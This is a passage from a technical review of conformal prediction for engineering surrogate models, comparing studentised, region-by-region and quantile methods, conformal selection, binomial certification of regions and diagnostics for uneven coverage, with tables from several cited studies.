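On the real datasets, the model mattered more than the score. These are the mean widths at a 90% target.

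| Score and model | Concrete strength | Airfoil noise | Power plant output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, neural network | 56.3 | 23.3 | 53.1 |
| Studentised, neural network | 59.0 | 22.3 | 51.4 |
| Absolute, Gaussian process | 33.9 | 13.2 | 17.8 |
| Studentised, Gaussian process | 42.6 | 14.1 | 20.1 |
| Quantile, boosted trees | 33.4 | 16.8 | 22.4 |

The neural networks seem to have learned almost nothing. Concrete strength in this dataset has a standard deviation of about 17 megapascals (MPa), so always predicting the overall average would require 90% intervals about 55 MPa wide. The network's intervals were 56 MPa wide, if the reported widths are in the original units, as they appear to be. Results on the other two datasets are similar. The Gaussian process did learn, and studentising made its intervals 6% to 26% wider.

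Some of the 99% widths in the paper are smaller than the 95% widths, which cannot happen when both come from the same scores. For the plain neural network on the concrete data, the widths at the four targets are 44.6, 56.3, 59.6 and 34.2. A finite 99% interval needs at least 99 calibration samples, and only the four largest of the ten dataset sizes provide that many. The paper doesn't explain how the other six were included in the average, but counting their widths as zero would fit the numbers. Four equal widths and six zeros would have a standard error of 41% of their mean, which matches the reported standard error of 14.0 on a mean of 34.2.

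If infinite widths were counted as zero, the true 99% average over the four usable sizes is 34.2/0.4, or about 86. The 95% average is affected only at the smallest size, where datasets have 16 calibration samples but need 19. Its corrected value is 59.6/0.9, or about 66, and the average widths then increase across the four coverage targets, as they should. Most of the 99% results for simulated data with several inputs show the same pattern. The table for one input seems to leave out the infinite intervals instead, so its 99% averages cover only datasets of 500 or more. The 80% and 90% widths are not affected.

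Kato and colleagues conclude that no score is consistently best. They measured only average coverage and average width, so their results don't show whether any score identified the harder inputs.

### Coverage by region with 87 calibration samples

Boruah (2026) tested this directly in *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, using 437 steel samples with 25 input variables to predict the stress that a steel can withstand under repeated loading. The study split the samples at random 50 times, each time using about 262 for training, 87 for calibration and 88 for testing. It defined four regions by predicted strength, with boundaries set from the training data. The model's errors had a standard deviation of 41 MPa in the region with the highest predicted strength and 16 MPa in the other three combined.

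Boruah estimated the spread by cross-fitting. This divides the training set into five parts, trains a model on four of them and computes its residuals on the fifth, then repeats the process until every training sample has a residual from a model that was not trained on it. A second model learns to predict the size of these residuals. This method uses no calibration samples to estimate the spread and avoids the bias of ordinary training residuals, but it requires the training data and the ability to retrain the model. The result still applies to the original model, because the threshold comes from that model's calibration errors. Boruah also kept the estimated spread, σ̂, at or above a tenth of the mean training residual.

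The table gives the results at a 90% target, with widths in MPa. The last row shows a Gaussian process's own intervals, without conformal calibration.

| Method | Average coverage | Average width | Coverage, three weaker groups | Coverage, strongest group | Width, three weaker groups | Width, strongest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single width | 91.8% | 98 | 97–98% | 76% | 98 | 98 |
| Studentised, cross-fitted | 90.6% | 95 | 90–94% | 87% | 65–72 | 170 |
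| Region by region | 93.0% | 107 | 92–94% | 94% | 73–74 | 201 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 92.0% | 200 | 91–99% | 82% | 116–200 | 342 |
| Gaussian process, uncalibrated | 88.7% | 73 | 90–97% | 74% | 64–73 | 89 |

Average width and average coverage do not show whether a method ranked the regions correctly. The first two rows are nearly identical on both measures, but they can lead to different decisions. With a tolerance of 50 MPa, an engineer relying on the single half-width of 49 would accept the model for the strongest steels, where about a quarter of the errors are larger than that. An engineer using the studentised half-width, which is 85 for those steels, would reject the model for them and still accept it for the three weaker groups.

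Both successful methods also widened their intervals roughly in proportion to the spread of the errors. Errors in the strongest group were about 2.7 times as spread out as elsewhere, and the intervals there were about 2.5 times as wide with studentised scores and 2.7 times as wide with region-by-region calibration.

Studentised scores still left the strongest group about 3 points short of the target coverage. Calibrating each region separately closed this gap, but the intervals were on average 12% wider than the studentised ones. Boruah attributes part of the extra width to rounding, with about 22 calibration samples per group, and gives the resulting level as 95.4%. That is 21/22, the threshold's position among the calibration scores. The average coverage is 21/23, or 91.3%, so rounding probably explains less of the extra width than Boruah suggests.

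Separate thresholds also made the widths noisier. In the weakest group, the standard deviation of the width across splits was 37% of its mean, compared with 22% for studentised scores. The threefold difference between the strongest group and the others would still be visible despite this noise. With ten regions instead of four, each would have only about nine calibration samples, and separate thresholds would probably lose their advantage.

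Quantile regression did badly because 262 training samples were too few for it to learn the percentiles. Before calibration, its intervals were already the widest, at 157 MPa, but covered only 77% of the true values. Calibration then added about 22 MPa at each end for every steel, including those whose intervals were already wide enough. Boruah expects the method to improve with better quantile models.

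These results come from one dataset with one way of drawing the regions, and the 50 splits reuse the same 437 samples. But the 18-point gap between the single width and region-by-region calibration in the strongest group is too large to be explained by chance variation between splits.

### Two comparisons with more calibration data

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models*, Lei-Cramer, Jones and Wendelberger (2026) tested three methods on a fusion emulator. In the experiments it imitates, lasers heat a container, which emits X-rays that compress a fuel capsule. Uneven compression reduces the energy released. The emulator estimates two kinds of unevenness, called mode 1 and mode 2, from X-ray images. It was trained on about 90,000 simulations, and another 2,630 were split equally, with 1,315 for calibration and 1,315 for testing.

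The emulator is a diffusion model, which gives a slightly different answer each time it runs, so its prediction is the average of several runs. The first method used the same interval width for every prediction. The second divided each residual by the standard deviation of 30 runs. The third, which Lei-Cramer and colleagues propose, divided each residual by the standard deviation of the true values of the 30 most similar training images. They reduced each image to six numbers to judge similarity, and gave more weight to the numbers that helped predict the true value.

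| Method | Mode 2: middle half of widths | Mode 2: coverage | Mode 1: middle half of widths | Mode 1: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.152 | 89.8% | 0.121 | 89.8% |
| Scaled by disagreement between 30 runs | 0.119–0.174 | 90.5% | 0.079–0.141 | 89.0% |
| Scaled by neighbours, 30 runs | 0.126–0.179 | 88.4% | 0.084–0.140 | 88.6% |
| Scaled by neighbours, 3 runs | 0.149–0.211 | 90.0% | 0.105–0.177 | 90.2% |

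With this many samples, measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so none of these figures differs clearly from the 90% target. The two adaptive methods gave similar interval widths when the emulator ran 30 times. The neighbour method also works for a model that always returns the same answer for a given input, where there is no disagreement between runs to measure.

However, its spread estimate measures how much the true values vary among similar images, not how large the emulator's errors are. The intervals would be too wide where the true value changes steeply and the emulator follows it well, and too narrow where similar images have similar true values but the emulator is wrong about all of them.

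Lei-Cramer and colleagues report that coverage was stable across input regions for both adaptive methods, but they give no regional coverage figures. They also count the neighbour method's slightly narrower intervals in sparse regions as an advantage. Narrower intervals are only better if they still contain the true values, and the sparse regions have the fewest test samples for checking this. Since the calibration set had 1,315 samples, the study provides little evidence about how the methods perform when calibration data are scarce.

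Quantile scores did better than studentised ones in an older benchmark, from *Split Localized Conformal Prediction* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2022). It used 13 datasets of 308 to 45,730 samples, with a fifth of each used for calibration, and averaged results over 20 random runs. The paper's own method estimates percentiles of the residuals at each input from nearby training samples, then corrects them with a single threshold from the calibration set. The table shows average interval widths at a 90% coverage target, after rescaling each dataset by the typical size of its true values.

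| Method | Ridge regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues' local percentiles | 2.12 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 2.25 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| Guan's localised method | 2.38 | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Studentised, mean absolute deviation | 2.94 | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| Lin and colleagues' localised method | – | – | 2.48 |

Coverage was between 89% and 91% for all of these methods except that of Lin and colleagues, which covered 93%. The studentised intervals were about 30% wider than the quantile intervals, whereas in Boruah's study they were less than half as wide. Sample size is a plausible reason, since most of Han and colleagues' datasets had thousands of training samples from which to learn percentiles, and Boruah had 262. This is an inference, because the two studies also used different models and spread estimates.

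Han and colleagues report coverage by subgroup for some datasets. On 10,886 records of bicycle hire, five methods designed to adapt to the input covered 89% to 91% of the true values in clear weather, but only 81% to 86% in snow, the rarest of the three weather types. The comparison did not include studentised scores.

### Do wider intervals mark larger errors?

Regional coverage shows whether the intervals contain the true value as often as they should in each region. To test whether the widths rank predictions correctly by reliability, a researcher can compute the correlation between interval width and the model's actual error. Even ideal widths score well below 1, because a single error can be small by luck where errors are usually large. In the earlier example with two equally common regions and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the ideal widths have a rank correlation of only 0.51 with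 the absolute errors. By comparison, the best values in Deutschmann and colleagues' smallest test, just under 0.4, are respectable.

Hatstatt and colleagues computed this correlation for polynomial surrogates, including some trained on only 40 simulations. It was close to zero for the jackknife+, whose interval widths vary little, and its sign changed between repetitions. It was positive in all 100 repetitions for full conformal prediction, and higher still for the bootstrap, which refits the surrogate to random resamples of the data and uses the spread of the resulting predictions. However, the bootstrap intervals had erratic coverage that was too low on average. Using the bootstrap spread as σ̂ in a studentised score might combine the better ranking with a coverage guarantee, but Hatstatt and colleagues did not try this.

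A similar change seems to fix the jackknife+. In *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees*, Jaber, Blot and colleagues (2024) divided the jackknife+ residuals by a Gaussian process's predicted standard deviation and found that interval width correlated significantly with error. But the Gaussian process in Boruah's study gave intervals that were too narrow for the strongest steels.

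The source of the errors may explain the difference. Apart from a few settings fitted to the data, the standard deviation of an ordinary Gaussian process depends only on how close the training inputs are to the point being predicted. This is useful for a deterministic simulation, where the surrogate tends to be wrong far from its training points, but not when one region has noisier measurements or less predictable behaviour than another with just as much data.

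Han and colleagues report a different correlation, between the interval's width and whether it contains the true value, and treat high values as good. If coverage were 90% at every input, this correlation would be zero. A high value means that narrow intervals miss the true value more often than wide ones. Their figures range from 0.35 to 0.61, but if the widths are roughly normally distributed and coverage is 90%, the maximum possible value is about 0.58, which requires every miss to fall among the narrowest tenth of the intervals. The paper may therefore have computed something other than what it describes, and these figures are not evidence about regions either way.

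Other studies check more than the averages. *Development and Evaluation of Conformal Prediction Methods for QSAR* (2023) sorts molecules into five groups by interval width and measures coverage in each. *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations* (2025) compares average width with average error, and reports that its own group-based method gives overly wide intervals when there are few samples. In the benchmark of *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025), methods designed to even out coverage across inputs did this better than the other methods.

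Many comparisons still report only averages. In *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) deliberately used average width as their only measure of how informative the intervals were. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) argues that the usual measures, coverage and length, have inherent limits. The table shows what the main experiments tested.

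| Study | Calibration samples | What it tested about regions |
|---|---|---|
| Kato and colleagues | 16 to 200 | nothing |
| Boruah | about 87 | coverage and width in four regions |
| Deutschmann and colleagues | 60 or more | correlation between width and error |
| Hatstatt and colleagues | none separate, 40 or 200 in total | correlation between width and error |
| Lei-Cramer and colleagues | 1,315 | width by region, and coverage without figures |
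| Han and colleagues | about 60 to 9,000 | coverage in subgroups of some datasets |

### What each method needs

These results favour two options for an engineer with a finished surrogate and 50 to 100 spare samples. If only two to four regions matter and each has at least 20 calibration samples, a separate threshold for each region is the safer choice. With more regions, a studentised score is more practical, provided σ̂ comes from held-out or cross-fitted residuals and has a sensible floor. Conformalised quantile regression looks least suitable because it needs many training samples and doesn't assess the surrogate itself. This advice is inferred from a handful of datasets, and only Boruah's study compares the first two options at this sample size.

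In the table, "measured" marks failures that one of these experiments observed, and "inferred" marks those that follow from the theory.

| Method | What it must learn | Which samples pay for it | What happens when they run short | What it says about regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single width | one threshold | calibration samples | coverage is too high or too low for all inputs together (measured) | nothing, since every input has the same width |
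| Studentised score | a spread estimate and one threshold | training or held-out residuals for the spread, calibration samples for the threshold | noisy widths, and occasionally enormous ones (measured) | ranks inputs by expected error, with correct coverage only if errors keep the same shape |
| Region by region | one threshold per region | calibration samples inside each region | noisy widths (measured), then infinite ones (inferred) | a half-width and a coverage guarantee for each region, but no detail within it |
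| Localised | a threshold around each input | calibration samples near that input | infinite intervals, or a window so wide that the widths barely vary (inferred) | a gradual map of expected error |
| Conformalised quantile regression | two percentiles of the true value and one correction | training samples for the percentiles, calibration samples for the correction | wide intervals everywhere, with low coverage in the hardest region (measured) | how predictable the true value is, not how accurate the existing model is |
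| Jackknife+ | the errors of many retrained models | all samples, used for both training and calibration | widths almost unrelated to the errors (measured for polynomial surrogates) | little, unless a spread estimate rescales the residuals |

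## When may a region be declared reliable?

The usual rule is to trust the model at x if the half-width there is at most the tolerance τ. This works when the half-widths are right, but they depend on estimates, and the rule is more likely to accept inputs where the estimate is too low. To avoid this, the engineer can choose the region before calibrating, confirm it on fresh samples, or use a procedure designed for selection. If τ and the region are fixed in advance, the engineer only needs to count the errors larger than τ, which takes at least 29 samples.

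### How the width rule goes wrong

Suppose the lifetime surrogate's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 20 hours everywhere. The spread estimate σ̂ is correct for half of the inputs, but by chance it is 10 hours for a quarter of them and 40 hours for the remaining quarter. With studentised scores, a 90% target and many calibration samples, the threshold q is about 2.02.

| σ̂ | Share of inputs | Half-width | Coverage | Errors within 25 h |
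|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 h | 25% | 20 h | 69% | 79% |
| 20 h | 50% | 40 h | 96% | 79% |
| 40 h | 25% | 81 h | 99.99% | 79% |

Average coverage is 90%, as guaranteed. But with a tolerance of 25 hours, the engineer accepts the inputs in the first row, where the intervals miss 31% of the true values and 21% of the errors exceed the tolerance. The engineer should have accepted none of these inputs, because the half-width needed to cover 90% of their errors is 33 hours.

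The average guarantee limits the probability that an input is accepted and its interval misses the true value. Only the earlier α/δ limit applies to the miss rate among accepted inputs. If the engineer accepts a quarter of the inputs at a 90% coverage target, up to 40% of their intervals can miss.

The probability that an input is both in a region and unsafe is easy to confuse with the share of the region's inputs that are unsafe. *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2024) defines a "conformal safety region" for classifiers that label inputs as safe or unsafe. Its formula limits that probability to ε, but its abstract describes a limit on that share, which is a stronger claim. If the region holds a tenth of all inputs and ε is 5%, the formula allows half of the inputs in the region to be unsafe.

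Prediction sets can meet their coverage target on average and still be wrong for most of the cases selected with them. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, searched for molecules active against HIV in a dataset where only 3% are active. They selected every molecule whose conformal prediction set contained only the label "active". At a 90% coverage target, about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive, and even at 99%, more than 35% were. Coverage averaged over all molecules was still correct, because about 90% of the sets at the 90% target contained both labels and therefore included the true one.

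### Correcting the intervals for selection

The simplest solution is to choose the region without using the calibration scores, such as "σ̂(x) is at most 12 hours", and then calibrate only on the samples inside it. In the example above, this gives a half-width of 33 hours, so the engineer correctly rejects the region. Only a quarter of the calibration samples fall there, so the engineer needs 36 samples in total to expect the nine required for a finite interval.

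Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general result for a user who applies the same selection rule to the calibration samples and the new input, then calibrates on the calibration samples that pass. The rule must treat all the samples alike, including the new one. The width rule, σ̂(x) ≤ τ/q, doesn't, because its cutoff depends on the calibration scores but not on the new sample's score.

Another repair keeps the width rule but raises the coverage target. Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, do this for a batch of new inputs:

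1. Accept every input whose half-width is at most τ at the target 1−α. Let s be the share accepted.
2. Recompute the half-widths at the stricter target 1−αs, and drop any accepted input whose half-width now exceeds τ.
3. Update s and repeat until no more inputs drop out. Report the intervals from the last round.

On average, at most a fraction α of the reported intervals miss the true value. Since their half-widths are at most τ, on average at most a fraction α of the accepted predictions have errors above τ.

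In the example, a quarter of the inputs pass at first, so the target rises to 97.5% and q to 3.31. The smallest half-width is now 33 hours, so with a tolerance of 25 hours all the inputs fail, as they should. With a tolerance of 35 hours, the quarter with the smallest σ̂ still passes, and its coverage is 90%.

The stricter target needs more calibration samples. The intervals can be finite only if n is at least 1/(αs) − 1. At a 90% target, that is 39 samples for accepting a quarter of the inputs and 199 for accepting a twentieth. Gazin and colleagues also offer a version that uses part of the calibration set to screen out inputs unlikely to get a narrow enough interval, then calibrates on the remaining samples that pass the same screen. This reduces the correction, because a larger share of the inputs that pass the screen is accepted, but it leaves fewer samples for calibration. *Confidence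 on the Focal* (2024) gives prediction sets for more complicated selection rules, including the one described next.

### Conformal selection

If the engineer needs a list of trustworthy predictions but no intervals, conformal selection is more direct. Jin and Candès developed it to find candidates, such as drugs or job applicants, whose unknown outcomes exceed a threshold. Here, the outcome is whether the surrogate's error is within τ, and a sample is bad if its error exceeds τ. The engineer needs n calibration samples, m new inputs and an uncertainty score u(x), such as σ̂(x), that is fixed before calibration.

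1. Find the bad samples in the calibration set.
2. For each new input x, compute a p-value:

   p(x) = (1 + number of bad calibration samples with uncertainty at most u(x)) / (n+1).

3. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and accept the k inputs with the smallest p-values. This step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once.

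A small p-value means that few bad calibration samples had uncertainty as low as the new prediction's. The false discovery rate, the average fraction of accepted predictions that are bad, is at most α.

Suppose there are 100 calibration samples and 200 new inputs, and α is 10%. If 80 of the new inputs and two bad calibration samples have σ̂ of at most 12 hours, those 80 inputs have p-values of at most 3/101 = 0.030. The limit for accepting 80 inputs is 0.1 × 80/200 = 0.040, so they pass. Raising the cutoff to 15 hours might add 30 inputs and three bad calibration samples. The largest p-value would then be 6/101 = 0.059, above the new limit of 0.1 × 110/200 = 0.055, so the larger set would fail.

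The p-value works because of the rank argument. We can line up the calibration samples and the new one with the bad samples first, in order of increasing uncertainty, and the others behind them. If the new sample is bad, its position in the line is the numerator of its p-value. The new sample is equally likely to be in any position, so the probability that it is bad and has a p-value of at most t is at most t. With a cutoff of 0.040, we therefore expect at most 0.040 × 200 = 8 bad inputs to pass, a tenth of the 80 accepted. This reasoning treats the cutoff as fixed, but Jin and Candès prove that the limit also holds when the procedure chooses the cutoff from the data.

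Accepting a share s of the inputs takes at least 1/(αs) − 1 calibration samples, as with the corrected intervals. At α = 10%, accepting half of the inputs takes at least 19 samples, and accepting a tenth takes at least 99.

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for deciding which machine-generated labels to keep. The method computes the p-value from the bad samples only, then corrects for how common bad samples are. These two changes cancel, so for the same uncertainty score it accepts the same inputs as the procedure above, which uses what Jin and Candès call a clipped score.

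In their regression experiments on protein folding, the target was for 10% of accepted predictions to be wrong, and the actual share was between 9% and 10% at each of three tolerated losses. The method accepted 27% of the correct predictions when the tolerated loss was 1, 50% when it was 4 and 98% when it was 9.

The guarantee holds for any uncertainty score, but with a poor score the method accepts few inputs. In an image classification test by Huang and colleagues with a 5% target, the method accepted 64% of the correct labels with one score and only 12% with another. They prove that, with unlimited data, the best score is the probability that the prediction at x is wrong. An engineer could approximate this probability by training a classifier on held-out samples to predict whether the error exceeds τ. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) notes that conformal p-values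 tend to be conservative, so the method may miss many inputs that qualify.

The false discovery rate is an average over calibration sets and batches, so the proportion of false discoveries in a single batch can be higher. Huang and colleagues measured this with a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions, using a 10% target and 1,000 repetitions.

| Calibration samples | Chance that over 10% of accepted answers are wrong | One run in ten has a wrong share above |
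|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 21% |
| 50 | 45% | 16% |
| 100 | 46% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 11% |

The pattern is much the same as for realised coverage. With ten samples, an engineer who relies on the 10% figure could easily get a list in which a fifth of the predictions are wrong.

The wrong acceptances may also be concentrated in one region. In Huang and colleagues' results, the overall share of wrong acceptances met the target, but the share for questions on machine learning exceeded it. Running the procedure separately for each subject fixed this, but each group then needs its own calibration samples, as in region-by-region calibration.

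### Testing a region that is fixed in advance

Sometimes the engineer already knows both the region and the tolerance τ, for example operating temperatures from 60 to 80 degrees and errors within 30 hours. The only unknown is then the share of errors in the region that are within τ. The model's error on each fresh simulation there is either within τ or not, so the engineer can estimate this share using the binomial distribution, without conformal prediction.

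To claim that at least 90% of errors are within τ, the engineer asks how likely the observed result would be if the claim were false. If the true share were 90% or less, the probability of no misses in n samples would be at most 0.9^n, which is below 5% from n = 29, as for the adjusted threshold in an earlier section. If the engineer allows one miss, the probability of passing is at most

0.9^n + n × 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1),

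which first falls below 5% at n = 46, where it is 4.8%. So 29 samples with no miss, or 46 with one, support the claim with 95% confidence.

These are minimum sizes, and a good region can easily fail the test. The table shows how likely a region is to pass for two values of the true share.

| Fresh samples in the region | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if 95% of errors are within τ | Chance of passing if 99% are |
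|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 98% |
| 103 | 5 | 59% | 99.9% |

An engineer who expects nearly all errors to be within tolerance can plan for 29 or 46 calibration samples. If the true share of errors within tolerance is only a little above 90%, even 100 samples may be too few to show that it exceeds 90%.

The engineer has to choose the sample size and the number of allowed misses beforehand. Someone who finds one miss in 29 samples and then runs 17 more, hoping for one miss in 46, gets two chances to pass. This raises the risk of wrongly accepting a region with a true share of 90% from under 5% to 7.2%. The samples must also be random draws from the inputs expected in the region.

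The engineer can use any method, including the width rule, to find a promising region in the calibration set, and then confirm it with the same test, as long as the test uses fresh samples. If the engineer wants to be confident about several regions at once, each one needs more samples, as an earlier section showed.

The adjusted conformal threshold that reaches 90% coverage with 95% confidence is the smallest tolerance that would pass this binomial test. With 29 samples, the threshold is the largest absolute residual, which is at most τ exactly when there are no misses. With 46 samples, it is the second largest, which is at most τ when there is no more than one miss. The threshold is more useful than the test when the engineer has not settled on τ or when several users have different tolerances, since each of them can compare their own τ with it afterwards.

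### Where conformal prediction is the wrong tool

*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) describes a mistake in several papers on the safety of control systems. Those papers applied conformal prediction to bound the probability of an unsafe outcome, using scores that were in effect 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. With such scores, the conformal set is either useful, containing only the safe outcomes, or trivial, containing every outcome.

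Suppose 20% of outcomes are unsafe, and the threshold is the largest of 29 scores. With probability 99.8%, at least one of the 29 outcomes is unsafe, which makes the conformal set trivial. The guarantee of 90% coverage with 95% confidence holds, but only because the set is nearly always trivial. Coppola and Mazo conclude that this guarantee does not estimate the probability of an unsafe outcome, and recommend a binomial confidence interval. An engineer could get a valid test from the conformal set by fixing the threshold's rank in advance and counting a trivial set as a failure, but this is equivalent to the binomial test.

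In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (April 2026) compared the holdout method with conformal prediction on reachable sets. A reachable set contains all the states a system can reach within a given time. They estimated one for the Duffing oscillator, a standard example of chaotic motion, and tested it on fresh simulations. For the holdout method, they counted how many simulations ended outside the estimated set and computed a binomial upper limit on the probability of ending there. For conformal prediction, they set the error level from the same count.

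A conformal guarantee is not valid if the error level is chosen after seeing the data, so Dietrich and colleagues made the guarantee hold for every possible count at once. K test samples give K + 1 possible counts, and each gets 1/(K+1) of the accepted risk. Over 50 trials with an accepted risk of one in a billion, the average limits on the probability of ending outside the set were as follows:

| Test samples | Holdout limit | Conformal limit |
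|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.26% | 2.80% |
| 15,000 | 0.73% | 0.84% |

The penalty can matter more with few samples and an ordinary confidence level. With 29 samples, no misses and 95% confidence, the holdout method guarantees that at least 90% of outcomes fall inside the set, while the conformal limit guarantees only 80%. The penalty comes from choosing the error level after counting the misses, so an engineer who fixes the number of allowed misses beforehand avoids it. Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout method for certifying a given set, and see a use for conformal prediction when the set is poor and needs adjusting.

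### Checking regional coverage afterwards

After calibrating the intervals, an engineer may want to know whether coverage is even across inputs. The usual check is to divide a labelled test set into bins, compute the coverage in each, and average the distances from the target. This average is called the coverage gap.

Even if true coverage is exactly 90% everywhere, noise makes the average gap between measured coverage and 90% about 5 percentage points with 20 test samples per bin and 2.4 points with 100. Larger bins reduce this noise, but they are more likely to mix easy and hard inputs, whose coverage errors cancel out.

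In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (December 2025), Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict from x whether the interval will contain the true value. If coverage is 90% at every input, no classifier can do better than always predicting a 90% chance. So if a classifier does better on samples it was not trained on, coverage is uneven.

The version they recommend works as follows for a 90% target.

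1. Divide the test set into five parts. For each part, train the classifier on the other four, so that it never scores its own training samples.
2. Where the classifier predicts coverage above 90%, a hit scores +0.1 and a miss −0.9.
3. Where it predicts coverage below 90%, a hit scores −0.1 and a miss +0.9.
4. Average the scores over all test samples.

If the classifier always predicts correctly whether coverage is above or below 90%, the expected result equals the average distance between coverage and the target. In the earlier example with two equally common regions, the single half-width gives almost 100% coverage in A and 80% in B. The average score is 0.1 in A, where nearly every sample is a hit, and 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.1 in B. The overall result is therefore 10 percentage points, which is the true average distance. Wrong predictions lower the expected result, so the measure tends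 to understate how uneven coverage is.

Braun and colleagues compared the measures on simulated data with eight input variables, only one of which affected the spread. They used 1,500 test samples and two sets of intervals, one with a constant width and one with exactly 90% coverage at every input.

| Measure | Constant width | 90% coverage everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| True average distance from 90% | 9.8 points | 0 |
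| Coverage gap between bins | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Classifier-based measure | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Coverage in the worst slab | 74% | 79% |

The bins barely distinguished the two, because clusters in eight dimensions mixed easy and hard inputs. Even 5,000 test samples did not fix this. The last measure searches many slices of the input space for the one with the lowest coverage, so it finds a slice where coverage is low by chance even when true coverage is perfect. It still had this problem with 50,000 samples.

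On the eight largest regression datasets in a public benchmark, Braun and colleagues measured how much unevenness each method detected, as a percentage of the most that any method found. Averaged over datasets and test sizes, LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, detected 69%, bins detected 34%, and the best classifier detected 73%. They recommend LightGBM as the default because it runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

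The classifier-based measure needs fewer samples than bins, but it is still unsuitable for very small test sets. When coverage is 90% everywhere, its standard error is about 0.3/√m for m test samples, which is 0.8 percentage points for 1,500 samples and 3 for 100. A test set of 100 also contains only about ten misses for the classifier to learn from. With so few samples, checking one or two regions chosen in advance makes more sense.

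A result near zero doesn't prove that coverage is even, since the classifier may have failed to find the pattern. The measure also counts coverage that is too high, which is harmless to someone who only worries about misses. Braun and colleagues show how to report excess coverage and low coverage separately. If the classifier points to a region with low coverage, the engineer can confirm it with a binomial test on fresh samples.

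### Finding where one model beats another

*Who Wins Where?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, July 2026) presents a conformal method for finding where each of two surrogate models is better. Each sample's score is the squared error of model A minus that of model B, so a negative score means A is more accurate on that sample. The method uses three separate sets of data.

1. Train both models on the first set.
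2. On the second set, estimate the average score around each input, θ̂(x), and its spread, σ̂(x), from the nearest samples.
3. On the third set, compute (score − θ̂(x))/σ̂(x) for each sample and take the k-th smallest value as the threshold q, as in split conformal prediction.
4. At a new input, declare A the winner if θ̂(x) + σ̂(x)q is below zero. Otherwise make no declaration for A.

The same steps with the models swapped give declarations for B. If both models are already trained, the first set is unnecessary.

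In one simulation, the true function was a straight line except for a strong oscillation in the middle sixth of the input range. Boosted decision trees predicted better in the middle, and linear regression predicted better elsewhere. Linear regression was so far off in the middle that the trees had the lower average error overall, but choosing the trees everywhere was right for only 29% of inputs. Choosing by the local average score was right for 82%. The conformal rule declared the trees better in only part of the middle section, and its rate of false declarations stayed below the target in all five simulations.

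Zhou and colleagues also compared a small neural network with linear regression on four public datasets. The network was better on average, but the local conformal rule found regions where linear regression had smaller errors. A version that used one average for all inputs made no declarations.

The guarantee has the same weakness as the width rule. It limits the joint probability that the method declares A the winner and that A does no better than B on that sample. If the method declares a winner for a fifth of the inputs at α = 10%, half of those declarations could be wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is an average over inputs, and that a map of winners at many points needs a further correction.

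The method also needs a lot of data. The simulations used 1,250 samples in each set, and the local averages become unreliable when there are many input variables. With fewer samples, the engineer can fix a region in advance, compare both surrogates with new simulations there, and count how often each has the smaller error. If B has the smaller error in all of the first five, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that B is better for more than half of the inputs in the region, since the probability of this result would otherwise be at most 0.5^5, or 3.1%.

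## What happens at inputs unlike the calibration data?

The coverage guarantee gives no information about a region without calibration samples. In such a region, plain split conformal prediction keeps its usual interval width, the width of a studentised interval depends on how the spread estimate σ̂ extrapolates, and a localised method returns an infinite or very wide interval. If the new inputs come from the same regions as the calibration data but in different proportions, reweighting the calibration samples restores average coverage but reduces the effective sample size.

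### Why the guarantee doesn't reach a gap

Suppose the engineer has 200 calibration samples at operating temperatures from 0 to 40 degrees and from 60 to 100, with none between 40 and 60. Suppose also that two surrogates make identical predictions outside this gap, but inside it one is accurate to within an hour and the other is wrong by 5,000 hours. Both have the same 200 residuals, so calibration gives the same result for both.

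This is consistent with the guarantee, which is an average over inputs from the same source as the calibration samples. Errors at 50 degrees have little effect on average coverage if that source rarely produces such a temperature, and none if it never does. When 1.5% of inputs fall in the gap, there is a 5% chance that 200 samples include none of them, and by the earlier α/δ limit a region this rare could have no coverage. If the engineer picks 50 degrees on purpose, the new input is not exchangeable with the calibration samples, and the rank argument fails.

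### What each method reports in the gap

Suppose the surrogate's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 hours below the gap and 30 hours above it. Each side has 100 of the 200 samples, evenly spaced. The table gives the interval half-widths in hours for a 90% coverage target, ignoring sampling noise.

| Method | 20 degrees | 48 degrees | 52 degrees | 80 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
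| Single width | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Studentised, σ̂ from the nearest samples | 16 | 16 | 49 | 49 |
| Studentised, σ̂ on a straight line across the gap | 16 | 30 | 36 | 49 |
| Localised, box kernel reaching 8 degrees each way | 16 | infinite | infinite | 49 |

The finite half-widths at 48 and 52 degrees are guesses. When σ̂ is estimated from the nearest samples, the half-width triples between these two temperatures, although no data support the difference. A smoother σ̂ avoids the jump, but the calibration set can't be used to check whether it is more accurate.

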